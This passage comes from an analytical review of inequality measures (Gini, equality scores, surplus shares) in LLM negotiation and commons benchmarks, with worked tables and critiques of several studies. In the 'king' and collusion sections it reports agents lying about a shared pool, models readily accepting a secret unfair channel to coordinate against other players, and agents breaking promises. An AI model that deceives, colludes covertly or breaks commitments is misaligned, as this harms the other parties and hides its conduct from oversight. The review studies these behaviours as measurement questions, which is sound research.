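| 13, 57 | 70 | 19% | 81% |
| −5, 75 | 70 | −7% | 107% |
| 10, −9 | 1 | 1,000% | −900% |
| 10, −10 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| −10, −5 | −15 | 67% | 33% |

In the last row, the agent with the larger loss appears to have the larger share. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by defining the share only when the total is positive. They also assign a failed negotiation a total of zero, so it has no surplus share.

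To analyze statistically what predicts a high share, they further restricted the data to deals in which both sides did strictly better than with no deal. That left 3,270 deals, all with shares between 0 and 1. The restriction suits that analysis, but it removes the deals that left an agent worse off for agreeing, which are often the ones an evaluator most needs to know about.

Zhu and colleagues therefore report separately how often agreements at least matched the no-deal payoff. Without extra prompts, most of their 13 models did so in 99% to 100% of cases, and the lowest rate was 95%. Adding prompts to help the models keep track of the talks and plan the next message could lower the rate, as it did for GPT-4.1 in negotiations over several issues, from 97% to 90%. Much stronger models have since appeared, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that more capable models more reliably avoid deals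 that are worse than no deal.

Some benchmarks count these bad deals as negative values in the average. Zhang and colleagues do this, as does *E-Commerce Bench (2026)*, in which agents run a business and negotiate with suppliers. The average then reflects losses, but a few large ones can cancel out many good deals.

Benchmarks also differ in whether they divide an agent's gain by the surplus the deal created, as Zhu and colleagues do, or by the surplus that was available, as Zhang and colleagues do. The two methods agree when the agents bargain only over a price, because any deal then creates the whole surplus, but they can differ when there are several issues. For example, if the best package would create 100 points of surplus and the agents settle on one that gives them 30 each, each has 50% of the surplus they created but only 30% of what was available. To account for this, Zhu and colleagues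 also report the surplus created as a fraction of the maximum.

One measure in *E-Commerce Bench* compares the buyer's surplus with that of an ideal buyer who closes every honest deal at the lowest price the supplier would accept. A buyer who scores 100% leaves its suppliers with no surplus, so the best possible score requires a winner-takes-all outcome.

The surplus share still depends on the units used to measure each side's gains. If A gains 50 points and B gains 25, A's share is 67%, but halving the scale of A's points reduces it to 50% for the same deal. This matters little in PieArena's property sale, where both sides' gains are in dollars and always add up to $200,000. It could matter more in a hiring scenario that scores each side in points.

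In the main analysis of the hiring experiment, students played the recruiter against GPT-5 in 20 sessions and the candidate in another 20. Doubling the recruiter's points would raise the students' shares in half of the sessions and lower them in the other half, so the students' average share against GPT-5 depends much less on the units than a comparison of recruiters with candidates would.

### What a report has to state

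Anyone who publishes a Gini coefficient or a winner-takes-all rate for agreements should state whether it describes the contract terms, the final payoffs or the gains over no deal. They should also give each agent's no-deal payoff, because without it readers can't tell whether an agreement with equal terms left someone worse off. If the comparison uses points, they should explain why a point is worth the same to both agents. If it uses surplus shares, they should say how they treat deals with a loss and cases where the total surplus is zero.

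The contract between the two copies of GPT-4.1 can be reported adequately in a few sentences. Blue promised Red 18 points for finishing, and Red promised Blue nothing. If both finish in six moves and Red supplies one chip, Red scores 83 and Blue 57. Without a deal, Red would score 70 and Blue 0. Red therefore gains 13 points, or 19% of the combined gain of 70. These scores are calculated from the terms rather than taken from play, and the same scoring rule applies to both players.

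## Failed deals, averages and the range a game allows

A failed negotiation still leaves each agent with a payoff, so an evaluator who averages over many games has to decide how to count failures. If agents A and B are dividing 100 points and failing to agree gives A 30 points and B none, the Gini coefficient (G) for that failure is 0.5. If both get 30 points, G is 0. If both get nothing, G is 0/0, which many studies count as 0, the value for perfect equality. The agents may behave identically in all three cases, which differ only in the no-deal payoffs the experimenter chose.

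### Agents that never trade

CT-Bench, the benchmark in which two players cross a board of coloured squares, has failures of two kinds. Suppose both players refused every trade and every contract on all 80 boards:

| Boards | Number | Scores (Red, Blue) | Joint reward | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 70, 70 | 1 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | 40 | 70, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mutually dependent | 20 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

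Joint reward would average 0.50, and both players would finish on 25% of the boards. The average G would be 0.25 if the evaluator counts joint failures as 0, and 0.33 if the evaluator drops them. Here are these agents next to two of the models that Wyse and colleagues tested without contracts:

| Players | Joint reward | Both finished | G, joint failures as 0 | G, joint failures dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
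| Never trade | 0.50 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.52 | 26% | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 43% | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Qwen-3-30B broke nearly all of its promises, and its results are almost the same as if it had never traded. GPT-4.1 cooperated far more, and its players averaged 60.9 points each on the mutually dependent boards, compared with 5.8 for Qwen-3-30B. That gap is enough to explain the whole difference in joint reward. However, GPT-4.1 has a higher G than Qwen-3-30B when joint failures count as 0.

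This happens because GPT-4.1 replaced joint failures with a mixture of successes and one-sided results. Its average score on the mutually dependent boards implies that both players finished about three quarters of the time and only one finished the rest of the time, which gives an average G of about 0.13. Qwen-3-30B's players usually both scored nothing on those boards, so its average G was at most a few hundredths. The overall gap between 0.26 and 0.28 is well within the margin of error, so GPT-4.1 was not reliably more unequal. But the G values alone don't show that GPT-4.1 was cooperating and Qwen-3-30B was not.

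Wyse and colleagues don't state how they score a game that neither player finishes, where G is 0/0, but their published averages fit a score of 0 better than leaving those games out. Qwen-3-30B's published G is 0.26, while leaving out the roughly 18 of its 80 games that neither player finished gives an estimate of 0.33. With points contracts, scoring those games as 0 gives an estimate of 0.25 and leaving them out gives 0.32, and the published value is 0.23. With natural-language contracts in the version where players swap chips on the spot, the estimates are 0.30 and 0.35, and the published value is 0.30. Only the code behind the averages could confirm which method was used.

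Under this convention, a pair of agents can lower its G by doing worse. If Red stopped short of the goal on every asymmetric board, both players would score nothing there, and the average G for agents that never trade would fall from 0.25 to 0.

### Equality from mutual defection

A different rule for 0/0 wouldn't remove the problem, because it also occurs in games where a failure still pays something. Han and colleagues measured inequality in 12,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Six language models each played copies of themselves for ten rounds per game. For this analysis, the researchers converted the penalties to payoffs between 0 and 1, so that a player gets 1 for defecting against a cooperator and the cooperator gets 0. If every round of a game went the same way, the average payoffs per round would be:

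| Every round | Payoffs | Total | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| One defects, the other cooperates | 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Both cooperate | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |

Han and colleagues measured equality as one minus G and plotted it against each pair's combined payoff. The plot was V-shaped, with equality highest among the poorest and richest pairs and lower in between.

They also show that the difference between the two players' average payoffs follows exactly from their moves. Say that a player exploits its partner when it defects and the partner cooperates. Then:

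payoff gap = |share of rounds in which A exploits B − share of rounds in which B exploits A|

If A exploits B in three rounds out of ten and B exploits A in one, the payoff gap is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per round. When both players make the same move, they get the same payoff, so the round adds nothing to the gap. When they make different moves, the exploiter gets exactly 1 more than its partner. The average gap per round is therefore the share of rounds in which A exploits B minus the share in which B exploits A.

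The formula held exactly in all 12,000 games, as it must if the payoffs were recorded correctly. The gap was zero in 31.9% of the games. It correlated at 0.901 with the share of rounds in which either player exploited the other, which suggests that one player did most of the exploiting within a game.

Han and colleagues conclude that inequality between the players measures a failure to coordinate, rather than a preference about how to share. That is a fair reading of this game, in which the players have identical payoffs and no way to propose a division, but it does not apply to bargaining. A buyer and a seller can both keep their promises and still agree on a price that gives one of them 90% of the surplus. On CT-Bench's asymmetric boards, the scores can be 70 and 0 without anyone breaking a promise. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the formula fails if mutual cooperation gives one player a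 higher payoff than the other.

The formula also describes the payoff gap, and G depends on the total as well. Suppose A exploits B once in ten rounds, and in the other nine they either both cooperate or both defect. These are the results over the ten rounds, first in payoffs and then in the original penalties:

| Other nine rounds | Payoffs (A, B) | G of payoffs | Penalties (A, B) | G of penalties |
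|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 8.2, 7.2 | 0.03 | 18, 28 | 0.11 |
| Both defect | 4.6, 3.6 | 0.06 | 54, 64 | 0.04 |

For the same moves, an evaluator will find the defectors more unequal when using payoffs and the cooperators more unequal when using penalties, because the two scales have different zero points.

Large changes in behaviour can leave G unchanged. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate varied between 27% and 91% as the researchers changed the size of the penalties, but across all the games they found no trend in G as the penalties grew. The models often changed in opposite directions, so some of the movement may have cancelled out in the pooled figure. But G also stays the same when a pair moves from constant defection to constant cooperation, even though the pair's payoff doubles, so a flat trend is weak evidence that behaviour didn't change.

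### The range a game allows

A game's rules can leave G little room to vary even when the agents reach a deal. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, added the Gini coefficient to the six-party game, in which the parties negotiate over a sports complex and their options combine into 720 possible packages. One party makes the final proposal. The software accepts it on behalf of any other party whose minimum score the package reaches, so the other five do not vote.

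With six agents, the Gini coefficient (G) can be as high as 0.83, but minimum scores rule out most of that range. Suppose every agent needs at least 50 points and can get at most 100. If all six meet their minimum, the most unequal result has some agents at 50 and the rest at 100, and G can't exceed 0.17. If the rules allow one agent to fall short and it gets nothing, the limit rises to 0.31.

García and colleagues calculated G for every acceptable package in the base game and in three variants with different parties and scores. The last two columns give the G of the models' final proposals, with the share of acceptable proposals in brackets:

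| Game | Acceptable packages | Their G: lowest, mean, highest | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77 | 0.04, 0.14, 0.26 | 0.11 (80%) | 0.12 (60%) |
| Game 1 | 57 | 0.05, 0.09, 0.14 | 0.10 (40%) | 0.09 (30%) |
| Game 2 | 66 | 0.03, 0.15, 0.27 | 0.10 (0%) | 0.11 (10%) |
| Game 3 | 89 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.21 | 0.12 (10%) | 0.14 (20%) |

In the base game, choosing at random among the acceptable packages would give an average G of 0.14. GPT-4o mini scored between 0.11 and 0.15 under six versions of the prompt, which is about the same as random choice. Across the four games, its G stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 while its share of acceptable proposals fell from 80% to zero.

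The same G can also mean different things in different games. A G of 0.14 is the average for acceptable packages in the base game but the maximum in Game 1. An evaluator who reports G for a game like this should also give the range of values the game allows.

A low G in this game is not evidence of good negotiating either. García and colleagues had the proposing party draft the final package without receiving any messages. GPT-4o mini's proposals were acceptable in 80% to 90% of these runs, compared with 80% when the parties talked. Its G was between 0.11 and 0.13 without communication and 0.11 with it. The proposer can make a sensible guess at a compromise from the game's public description, which explains, for instance, that an environmental group fears for the local dolphins and that other cities want compensation.

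In the base game, 62 of the 77 acceptable packages are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other package would help one party without hurting another. Once the parties reach an acceptable package, most of what remains to negotiate is who gets more. G is probably too coarse to measure that division well, partly because it seems to use the parties' whole scores rather than their gains over the minimum. If two parties who each need 50 points end with 55 and 75, the G of their scores is 0.08, while the G of their gains, 5 and 25, is 0.33.

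### Greedy and adversarial parties

In other runs, García and colleagues told one party to be greedy, meaning that it should care only about its own score, or adversarial, meaning that it should sabotage the deal. An adversarial party either chose its own victim or had a specified target. These runs used one fixed version of the prompt, so the cooperative figures differ slightly from those above:

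| Variant | GPT-4o mini: G (acceptable) | Qwen 2.5 32B: G (acceptable) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.14 (70%) | 0.12 (100%) |
| Cooperative, no communication | 0.19 (30%) | 0.13 (100%) |
| Greedy | 0.27 (0%) | 0.19 (30%) |
| Greedy, no communication | 0.42 (0%) | 0.20 (0%) |
| Adversarial, own choice of victim | 0.12 (90%) | 0.12 (100%) |
| Adversarial, specified target | 0.13 (70%) | 0.13 (90%) |

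García and colleagues conclude that the measure helps to identify greedy agents. It does rise when a party is greedy, but mostly because the final proposals were unacceptable. The average G of 0.42 is far above 0.26, the highest G of any acceptable package in the base game. The share of acceptable proposals shows this more directly.

The high G values also describe divisions that never took effect. When the talks fail, each party gets a no-deal score that is fixed in advance. If G came from those scores, it would be the same for all the greedy runs with no acceptable deal. Their values are 0.20, 0.27 and 0.42, so G must describe the rejected proposals. A G of 0.42 therefore reflects what the proposer wanted, not what the parties received.

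The adversarial results surprised the researchers because a party trying to sabotage another made almost no difference to G. They attribute this to the proposer paying little attention to the other parties, which fits the results without communication. But some sabotage might also have succeeded without changing G much. If six parties would each have scored 60 and the saboteur cuts its target's score to 30, G rises only from 0 to 0.08. If the target would otherwise have had the highest score, the same attack could even lower G. Comparing the target's score with and without the saboteur would show whether the attack worked.

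### Averages that hide who keeps winning

Suppose two agents play 100 games worth 100 points each and take turns winning all the points. Every game has a G of 0.5, so the average is 0.5. But each agent finishes with 5,000 points, so the G of their totals is 0. An evaluator can report either the average, which measures inequality within individual games, or the G of the totals, which measures inequality over the whole series.

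The first method calculates G for each game and then averages. The second adds up each agent's payoffs and calculates G once, which gives a cumulative G. Two games are enough to show how far apart they can be:

| First game | Second game | Average of per-game G | Cumulative G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0 | 0, 100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 1, 0 | 50, 50 | 0.25 | 0.005 |

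Only the cumulative G distinguishes the first two rows. The last two rows differ because a simple average gives a game for one point as much weight as a game for 100 points, while the cumulative G gives more weight to larger games.

For two agents, the cumulative G is never higher than the average of the per-game G values weighted by each game's total payoff. It is lower only when each agent wins some games, so that their advantages at least partly cancel out. The difference therefore measures how much the agents took turns winning.

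Whether the cumulative G or the per-game values are more useful depends on whom the agents represent. If the same two companies trade every week, a loss one week and a gain the next may balance out, so the cumulative G is the better description. If each game involves a different pair of customers, a later win by someone else doesn't compensate the person who lost, so the per-game values matter more. In self-play, adding up payoffs by agent makes sense only if each agent's label stands for something lasting, such as the role of buyer.

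Han and colleagues calculate the payoff gap from each player's total over the ten rounds of a game. If A exploits B in five rounds and B exploits A in the other five, the gap is zero and so is the game's G. Each player averages 0.5 per round, less than the 0.8 each would have averaged if both had always cooperated. Averaging G over the rounds would instead give 0.5, because one player received the entire payoff in every round.

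A cumulative G avoids most 0/0 problems, since a game in which both agents get nothing leaves the totals unchanged. For the same reason, it does not reflect how many games failed.

### Leaving out failed negotiations

Dropping failures is the obvious remedy for 0/0, but it can distort the comparison too. Consider three pairs of agents that each play ten games for $100, with nothing for either agent if they fail to agree:

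| Pair | Deals | Failures | G, failures as 0 | G, deals only | Poorer agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 at 80–20 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.30 | $80 |
| Second | 10 at 65–35 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | $350 |
| Third | 1 at 50–50 | 9 | 0 | 0 | $50 |

If failures count as 0, the first pair seems more equal than the second, although its deals were more lopsided and its poorer agent earned less than a quarter as much. Dropping the failures puts these two pairs in the right order. The third pair has a G of 0 by both methods, even though one of its agents may have demanded the whole $100 in nine games and been refused each time. A G for deals alone measures only accepted divisions, so a high refusal rate can make a greedy bargainer look fair.

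Some negotiations fail because of formatting rather than bargaining. In the six-party game, the parties must put their public message and proposed package between special markers, and small models often omit the markers. In *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) end a negotiation when their software can't extract a valid public message. They record it separately as a failure and exclude it from their measures, which include G and alternatives such as the lowest party's score. This seems reasonable as long as readers can see how many negotiations were excluded, because a formatting mistake isn't evidence of how a model shares.

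García and colleagues also list failed runs separately, but they seem to be inconsistent about including them in success rates. They ran each model ten times. Llama 3.1 8B failed to complete one run, and its success rate of 44% must be 4 out of the remaining 9. Qwen 2.5 1.5B failed to complete six runs and has a success rate of 30%. That can't be a fraction of the remaining four, so it is presumably 3 out of 10. Counting only the four runs it completed would raise its rate to 75%, close to the best in the study.

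Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that when the proposing party's last offer was invalid, the original version of the benchmark replaced it with that party's most recent valid offer. This turned some failures into agreements that the party had not proposed in the final round, which inflated the success rate. It would also give a failed negotiation an ordinary-looking G.

The right way to handle failed deals depends on the purpose. An evaluator can separately report the deal rate, the G for completed deals, and the number of runs excluded for technical reasons. Readers can then calculate the other averages themselves, which they can't do from a single G that combines deals and failures.

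### How many games are enough

Small differences in G are often uninformative because too few games were played. García and colleagues' averages come from ten runs per model. Acceptable packages in the game have a G between 0.04 and 0.26, so a standard deviation of 0.05 for individual proposals is plausible. With that standard deviation, the 95% margin of error for ten runs is about ±0.04. The differences between prompts, whose averages range from 0.11 to 0.15, could therefore easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02 between two models, an evaluator would need about 100 runs of each.

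Repeating a run adds information only if the result can vary. Without communication, Qwen 2.5 32B produced the same output every time, so ten runs gave no more information than one.

In CT-Bench, the margin of error is easy to approximate, because nearly every game has a G close to 0 or 0.5. If *p* is the share of games with a single finisher and *n* is the number of games, then:

95% margin for G ≈ 1.96 × 0.5 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

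For Qwen-3-30B, with *p* = 0.52 and *n* = 80, this gives 0.055, and the published margin is 0.06. For GPT-4.1, with *p* = 0.58 and *n* = 400, it gives 0.024, and the published margin is 0.02.

GPT-4.1's smaller margin of error may be too small, because the formula treats all 400 games as independent when they are repeated runs on the same 80 boards. The repeated runs do reduce the uncertainty about how GPT-4.1 does on these 80 boards, but the margin for new boards of the same kinds is probably closer to the 0.05 or so that 80 independent games would give.

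Han and colleagues avoid a similar mistake by resampling whole games. The two players in a game respond to each other, and each round affects the next, so results within a game are not independent. To estimate the uncertainty in cooperation rates, they drew 1,500 random samples of whole games from their data, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the rate for each sample. The middle 95% of these values is the confidence interval. An evaluator can use the same method for G by resampling whole games, or whole boards when each board has several runs.

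Estimating a winner-takes-all rate takes even more games, because each game gives only a yes or a no. With 40 contracts and an observed rate of 39%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. An observed rate of zero can be especially misleading, because even if the true rate is 26%, about one in 20 sets of ten games will contain no winner-takes-all outcome.

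## Equality scores in games about shared resources and unequal power

Researchers who study groups of AI agents often report the equality score, one minus G, instead of the Gini coefficient. The score comes from work on shared resources such as fisheries, where agents don't sign a deal. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) used it for twelve simulated agents that picked apples on a grid.

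### From apple pickers to language models

Each apple picker was a small neural network that learned by trial and error. Apples grew back faster when other apples were nearby, and once the agents had picked every apple in an area, nothing regrew there until the game restarted. Each agent therefore did best by picking quickly, even though the group would have done better if they had all held back.

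Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number could describe how such a group was doing, so they reported four measures. Efficiency was the total reward. Sustainability was the average time at which agents picked their apples, which is later if the apples last. Agents could zap each other out of the game for 25 steps, and peace measured how much of the time they stayed in play. They based equality on each agent's total reward over a whole game.

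As the agents got better at picking apples, the group's total harvest fell. At the worst point in training, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. The harvest recovered after they learned to zap each other, because fewer agents were then picking at any moment. The efficiency and sustainability scores rose during this recovery, and the peace score fell.

The equality score was most informative on maps with walled regions. An agent could keep the others out of a region that had only one entrance, and equality was lower on these maps than on maps with more entrances or no walls. Because the score could not show whether the same agent did best every time, the researchers also tracked the most successful early agent through the rest of training. That agent's lead faded when the regions were equally rich and persisted when one was richer than the others.

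These agents had no way to bargain, as Perolat and colleagues point out. Piatti and colleagues applied the equality score to language models, which can bargain. In the fishing version of their game, GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double every month. About 54% of what the agents said was negotiation, such as persuading others or seeking consensus.

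Equality scores can distinguish between groups with the same survival time and total harvest. Groups running on Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, two of the weakest models, all used up the resource in the first month of every run and took an average of 20 units per agent. But the 8B groups had an equality score of 57 out of 100, compared with 91 for the 70B groups, because agents in the 8B groups took very different amounts.

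Piatti and colleagues also added a greedy newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents after giving them three months to settle down. Survival fell from 53% to 33% of runs and equality from 94 to 72. Even a newcomer with modest catches would lower equality because it arrives late. If everyone catches 10 tons a month for the full year, the newcomer ends with 90 tons and the others with 120, and equality is about 96. If the fish run out after six months, equality is about 91. Late arrival therefore explains only part of the drop, but readers can't tell from the score whether the newcomer ended up with more or less than the others.

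Later studies used the same equality score in modified versions of the game. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) uses the same six measures as the original. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds leaders who guide the discussion while each agent still chooses its own catch. Groups with a permanently prosocial leader survived every run and had an equality score of 0.97, while groups with a permanently competitive leader collapsed after one cycle and had a score of 0.73. In that comparison, the equality score adds little information beyond survival.

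In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover that. When fish were plentiful, 75% of runs with lawmaking reached the end without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of runs with no lawmaking, though this difference could be chance given how many comparisons Rehm made. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.079 to 0.045, also within the margin of error.

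In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units a round, while five agents need 35. Rehm tried letting the models reason at length before they proposed laws and voted, and separately tried giving the group a treasury of 100 units. Each change raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, or 11 runs out of 40. However, G averaged 0.17 with extended reasoning and 0.09 with the treasury.

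All eleven surviving groups with extended reasoning had expelled members, while ten of the eleven surviving groups with a treasury kept all five agents. An expelled agent stops earning, which probably explains the higher G in the groups with extended reasoning. The margins of error overlap slightly, and a count of expelled members is more direct evidence, but an evaluator who saw only the survival rate would have no reason to count them.

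### A boss or a king

All agents in GovSim have the same rights, whereas *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one of four agents more power, following a laboratory experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people. The agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent's payoff in a round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves.

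When an agent takes another $3 from the pool, it earns $1 but reduces its share of the remainder by $0.75, so it gains $0.25 that round. Each of the other three agents loses $0.75, and less money is left in the pool to grow.

In the symmetric game, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. A boss has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last and has no limit, so it can empty the pool. In a fourth game, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and it can lie. These are the averages for six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B), each of which played every game five times against copies of itself:

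| Game | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Total payoff | Efficiency | Leader's share of what the others left | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 90% | $912 | 0.90 | n/a | 0.99 |
| Boss | 47% | $625 | 0.62 | 31% | 0.95 |
| King | 23% | $308 | 0.40 | 56% | 0.89 |
| King who can lie | 13% | $260 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.79 |

Compared with each model's result in the symmetric game, survival fell by an average of 53% with a boss, 77% with a king and 87% with a king who could lie. Efficiency, the total taken from the pool as a fraction of what the agents could have taken sustainably over 12 rounds, fell by 32%, 54% and 61% in the same three cases. With five more models included, the drop in survival under a boss was smaller, at 35%, but the drops under the two kinds of king changed little.

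The names "king" and "peasant" don't seem to explain the results. With neutral labels instead, GPT-4o mini still collapsed in all five runs and GPT-4o still survived all five. Kings who could lie about the pool did so in 94% of rounds, and most of the models understated it, which encouraged the others to take less.

On average, the equality score falls along with the other measures, so it seems to add little information. It is also less sensitive here than in GovSim, because everyone gets an equal share of the remainder. If the agents take $60 and leave $60, each gets $15 from the remainder and an average of $5 from its own harvest. Three quarters of the total payoff is then split equally, however unevenly the agents harvest.

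The individual models are more interesting. With three followers on equal payoffs and a richer leader, G is the leader's share of the total minus one quarter, so the published scores give a rough idea of who earned what:

| Model and game | Rounds survived | Total payoff | Equality | Leader's estimated payoff | Each follower's estimated payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, boss | 12 | $942 | 0.938 | $294 | $216 |
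| GPT-5, king | 3.8 | $185 | 0.952 | $55 | $43 |
| GPT-4o mini, king | 1 | $42 | 0.653 | $25 | $6 |

GPT-5's boss game is the clearest case of inequality that survival and total payoff don't capture. All five runs lasted 12 rounds, efficiency was a perfect 1, and the total payoff was slightly higher than the $925 in the symmetric game. But equality fell from 1.000 to 0.938, meaning the boss earned about a third more than each worker. Compared with the symmetric game, where everyone earned about $231, each worker earned around $15 less and the boss earned more than $60 extra.

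An equality score of 0.938 looks close to perfect, and a reader could easily dismiss it. GPT-5 also scored higher with a king than without one, so ranking the two games by equality would put the game with a king first, even though its pool collapsed in every run and the total fell by 80%.

GPT-4o mini's kings took 96% of what the peasants left, and the pool collapsed in the first round. The king won about 60% of the payoffs, but this was only $25, while the same model earned about $258 as an ordinary citizen in the symmetric game. The equality score shows the king's large advantage over its peasants but not how much more it could have earned.

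Early collapse does not always lower equality. With o4-mini as king, the pool lasted an average of 1.2 rounds, but equality was 0.930. The peasants took more than their sustainable share on every move, so the king had little chance to get far ahead of them.

The leader's extraction rate, which is its average share of what the others left, helps to separate these cases because it describes one specific agent. Across the six models, higher rates were strongly correlated with earlier collapse of the pool (−0.93). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a king who takes nearly everything leaves almost nothing to regrow. The rate also doesn't measure the followers' behaviour. For example, o4-mini's king took 90% of the remainder, but only after the peasants had already taken most of the pool.

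People in the original experiment were more restrained than some of the models. Human kings took $18.16 on average, compared with $17.40 for GPT-4o and $72.60 for GPT-4o mini in the first round. GPT-4o mini's choice is harder to justify because the models had eleven more rounds to play, while the people played only once and had no future harvests to protect. Much stronger models have since replaced all six, so these results are more useful for understanding the measure than for judging how current models behave.

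### A private channel between two players

Agents can also gain power by forming an alliance. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* offers agents a channel through which two players can secretly coordinate. The offer states that the channel is unfair, and the channel opens only if both players agree. Ten of the twelve models tested accepted at least 98% of such offers.

The researchers then measured the channel's effect on payoffs with four small open-weight models playing against each other in two games. *Liar's Bar* is a card game about bluffing. In *Cleanup*, players collect apples but must also keep a river clean so that the apples continue to grow. Equality fell from 0.741 without the channel to 0.595 with it in *Liar's Bar*, and from 0.937 to 0.670 in *Cleanup*.

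The two drops look alike but have different causes. Here are the mean scores per game before and after the channel opened:

| Game | Each ally | Each other player | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Liar's Bar* | 10.3 → 31.8 | 3.0 → 3.1 | 27 → 70 |
| *Cleanup* | 6.8 → 5.9 | 5.5 → 0.3 | 25 → 12 |

In *Liar's Bar*, the allies tripled their scores and the others stayed where they were. In *Cleanup*, the allies gained nothing and the others lost almost everything. The combined score more than doubled in one game and halved in the other, so total payoff alone would make the alliance look beneficial in *Liar's Bar*. Equality flags a problem in both games, but it can't tell an evaluator whether the allies gained or the others lost. (The *Liar's Bar* players were already unequal without the channel, probably because some of the models were simply better at the game.)

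The researchers calculated equality from each player's cumulative score over the whole series rather than game by game. This matches the original definition by Perolat and colleagues, who used total rewards over a full episode. It also avoids the negative scores possible in a single game of *Liar's Bar* and the near-zero totals possible in a single game of *Cleanup*.

But a cumulative score also mixes the games before an alliance with those after it, which distorts the study's comparison between the channel and a separate condition where the allies received strategic hints instead. Equality in *Cleanup* was 0.786 with the hints, which makes them seem less harmful than the channel, but they were available only from game 10 of 20, while the channel was available from game 5. Equality calculated from the mean scores after each tool arrived, assuming equal scores within each pair, is about 0.55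 with the channel and 0.51 with the hints.

The hints were therefore at least as damaging once the allies had them. The researchers checked that the ranking also holds when they average the per-game values, but that average has the same flaw if it includes the earlier games. In *Liar's Bar*, both tools became available at game 20, so the comparison there is fair.

### When there is no agreement to inspect

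After a one-off negotiation, an evaluator can read what the agents agreed and compare it with what each would have had without a deal. In GovSim, the agents may agree on a catch limit in conversation, but each then chooses its catch privately. The final payoffs depend on dozens of these choices.

Suppose five fishers agree to take 10 tons each, but one takes 30. Equality for that month is 0.77. It would also be 0.77 if all five had agreed that this fisher should have 30, perhaps because it had caught nothing the month before. To tell a broken promise from an unequal agreement, the evaluator has to compare the conversation with the catches. In the second case, the score may rise over a longer period as the fishers' totals even out.

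There is no obvious no-deal payoff either. One candidate is what the agents would get if everyone rushed to empty the lake. In GovSim, that is an average of 20 tons each, but a faster or greedier agent might get more.

When agents share a resource, how they divide it can also change the total, which doesn't happen with a fixed sum. In a commons, how agents share one harvest affects whether there will be another, and equal shares can be the wrong choice. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* simulates simple agents, without language models, that can contribute to pools shared with their neighbours. The pools grow, and a rule divides the result.

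When everyone in a pool received an equal share, including agents who contributed nothing, cooperation and resources both fell to almost zero. Sharing in proportion to contributions kept about half the agents cooperating, but G was about 0.65. A planner trained to choose the shares achieved nearly full cooperation with a G of about 0.3. A simpler rule based on the planner's choices left about as much inequality as equal sharing would if everyone cooperated. That inequality presumably arises because agents with more neighbours belong to more pools.

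## Bargaining between agents of unequal ability

A king in a shared-resource game does well because the rules favour it. Even when the rules are the same for everyone, one person's agent may run on a better model than another's. The better model could find deals worth more in total, take a larger share of each deal, or both. The person on the other side has good reason to care which of these happens.

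Suppose two agents on the same weak model usually create a surplus of 60 points and split it equally. One side then switches to a stronger model. Here are four possible results:

| Effect of the stronger model | Surplus | Stronger side's gain | Weaker side's gain | G of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Enlarges the surplus | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Enlarges it and takes more | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.20 |
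| Enlarges it and takes much more | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Only takes more | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.17 |

A weak agent gets 30 when it splits a surplus of 60 equally with another weak agent, so it needs at least 30% of a surplus of 100 to do as well against a stronger one. The Gini coefficient (G) does not measure whether the weaker agent meets this threshold. G is higher when the stronger agent gets 70 and the weaker gets 30, which leaves the weaker agent no worse off, than when they get 40 and 20, which leaves it with a third less. G would also be the same if the two agents' payoffs were swapped.

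Self-play can't separate these cases, because both sides run on the same model. A model that takes 80% of the gains when bargaining with weaker opponents might split evenly with its own copy. *SidConArena* (2026), a bargaining game in which agents can create value together, therefore ranks models both by their scores when one model controls every player and by their results in tournaments that mix models. The two rankings are related but not identical. A model with a middling score among its own copies can still compete in mixed games if it bargains more assertively.

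To find out who benefits from a better model, researchers pair different models and report each side's payoff or share of the surplus (the combined gain over no deal).

### More than thirty models in three games

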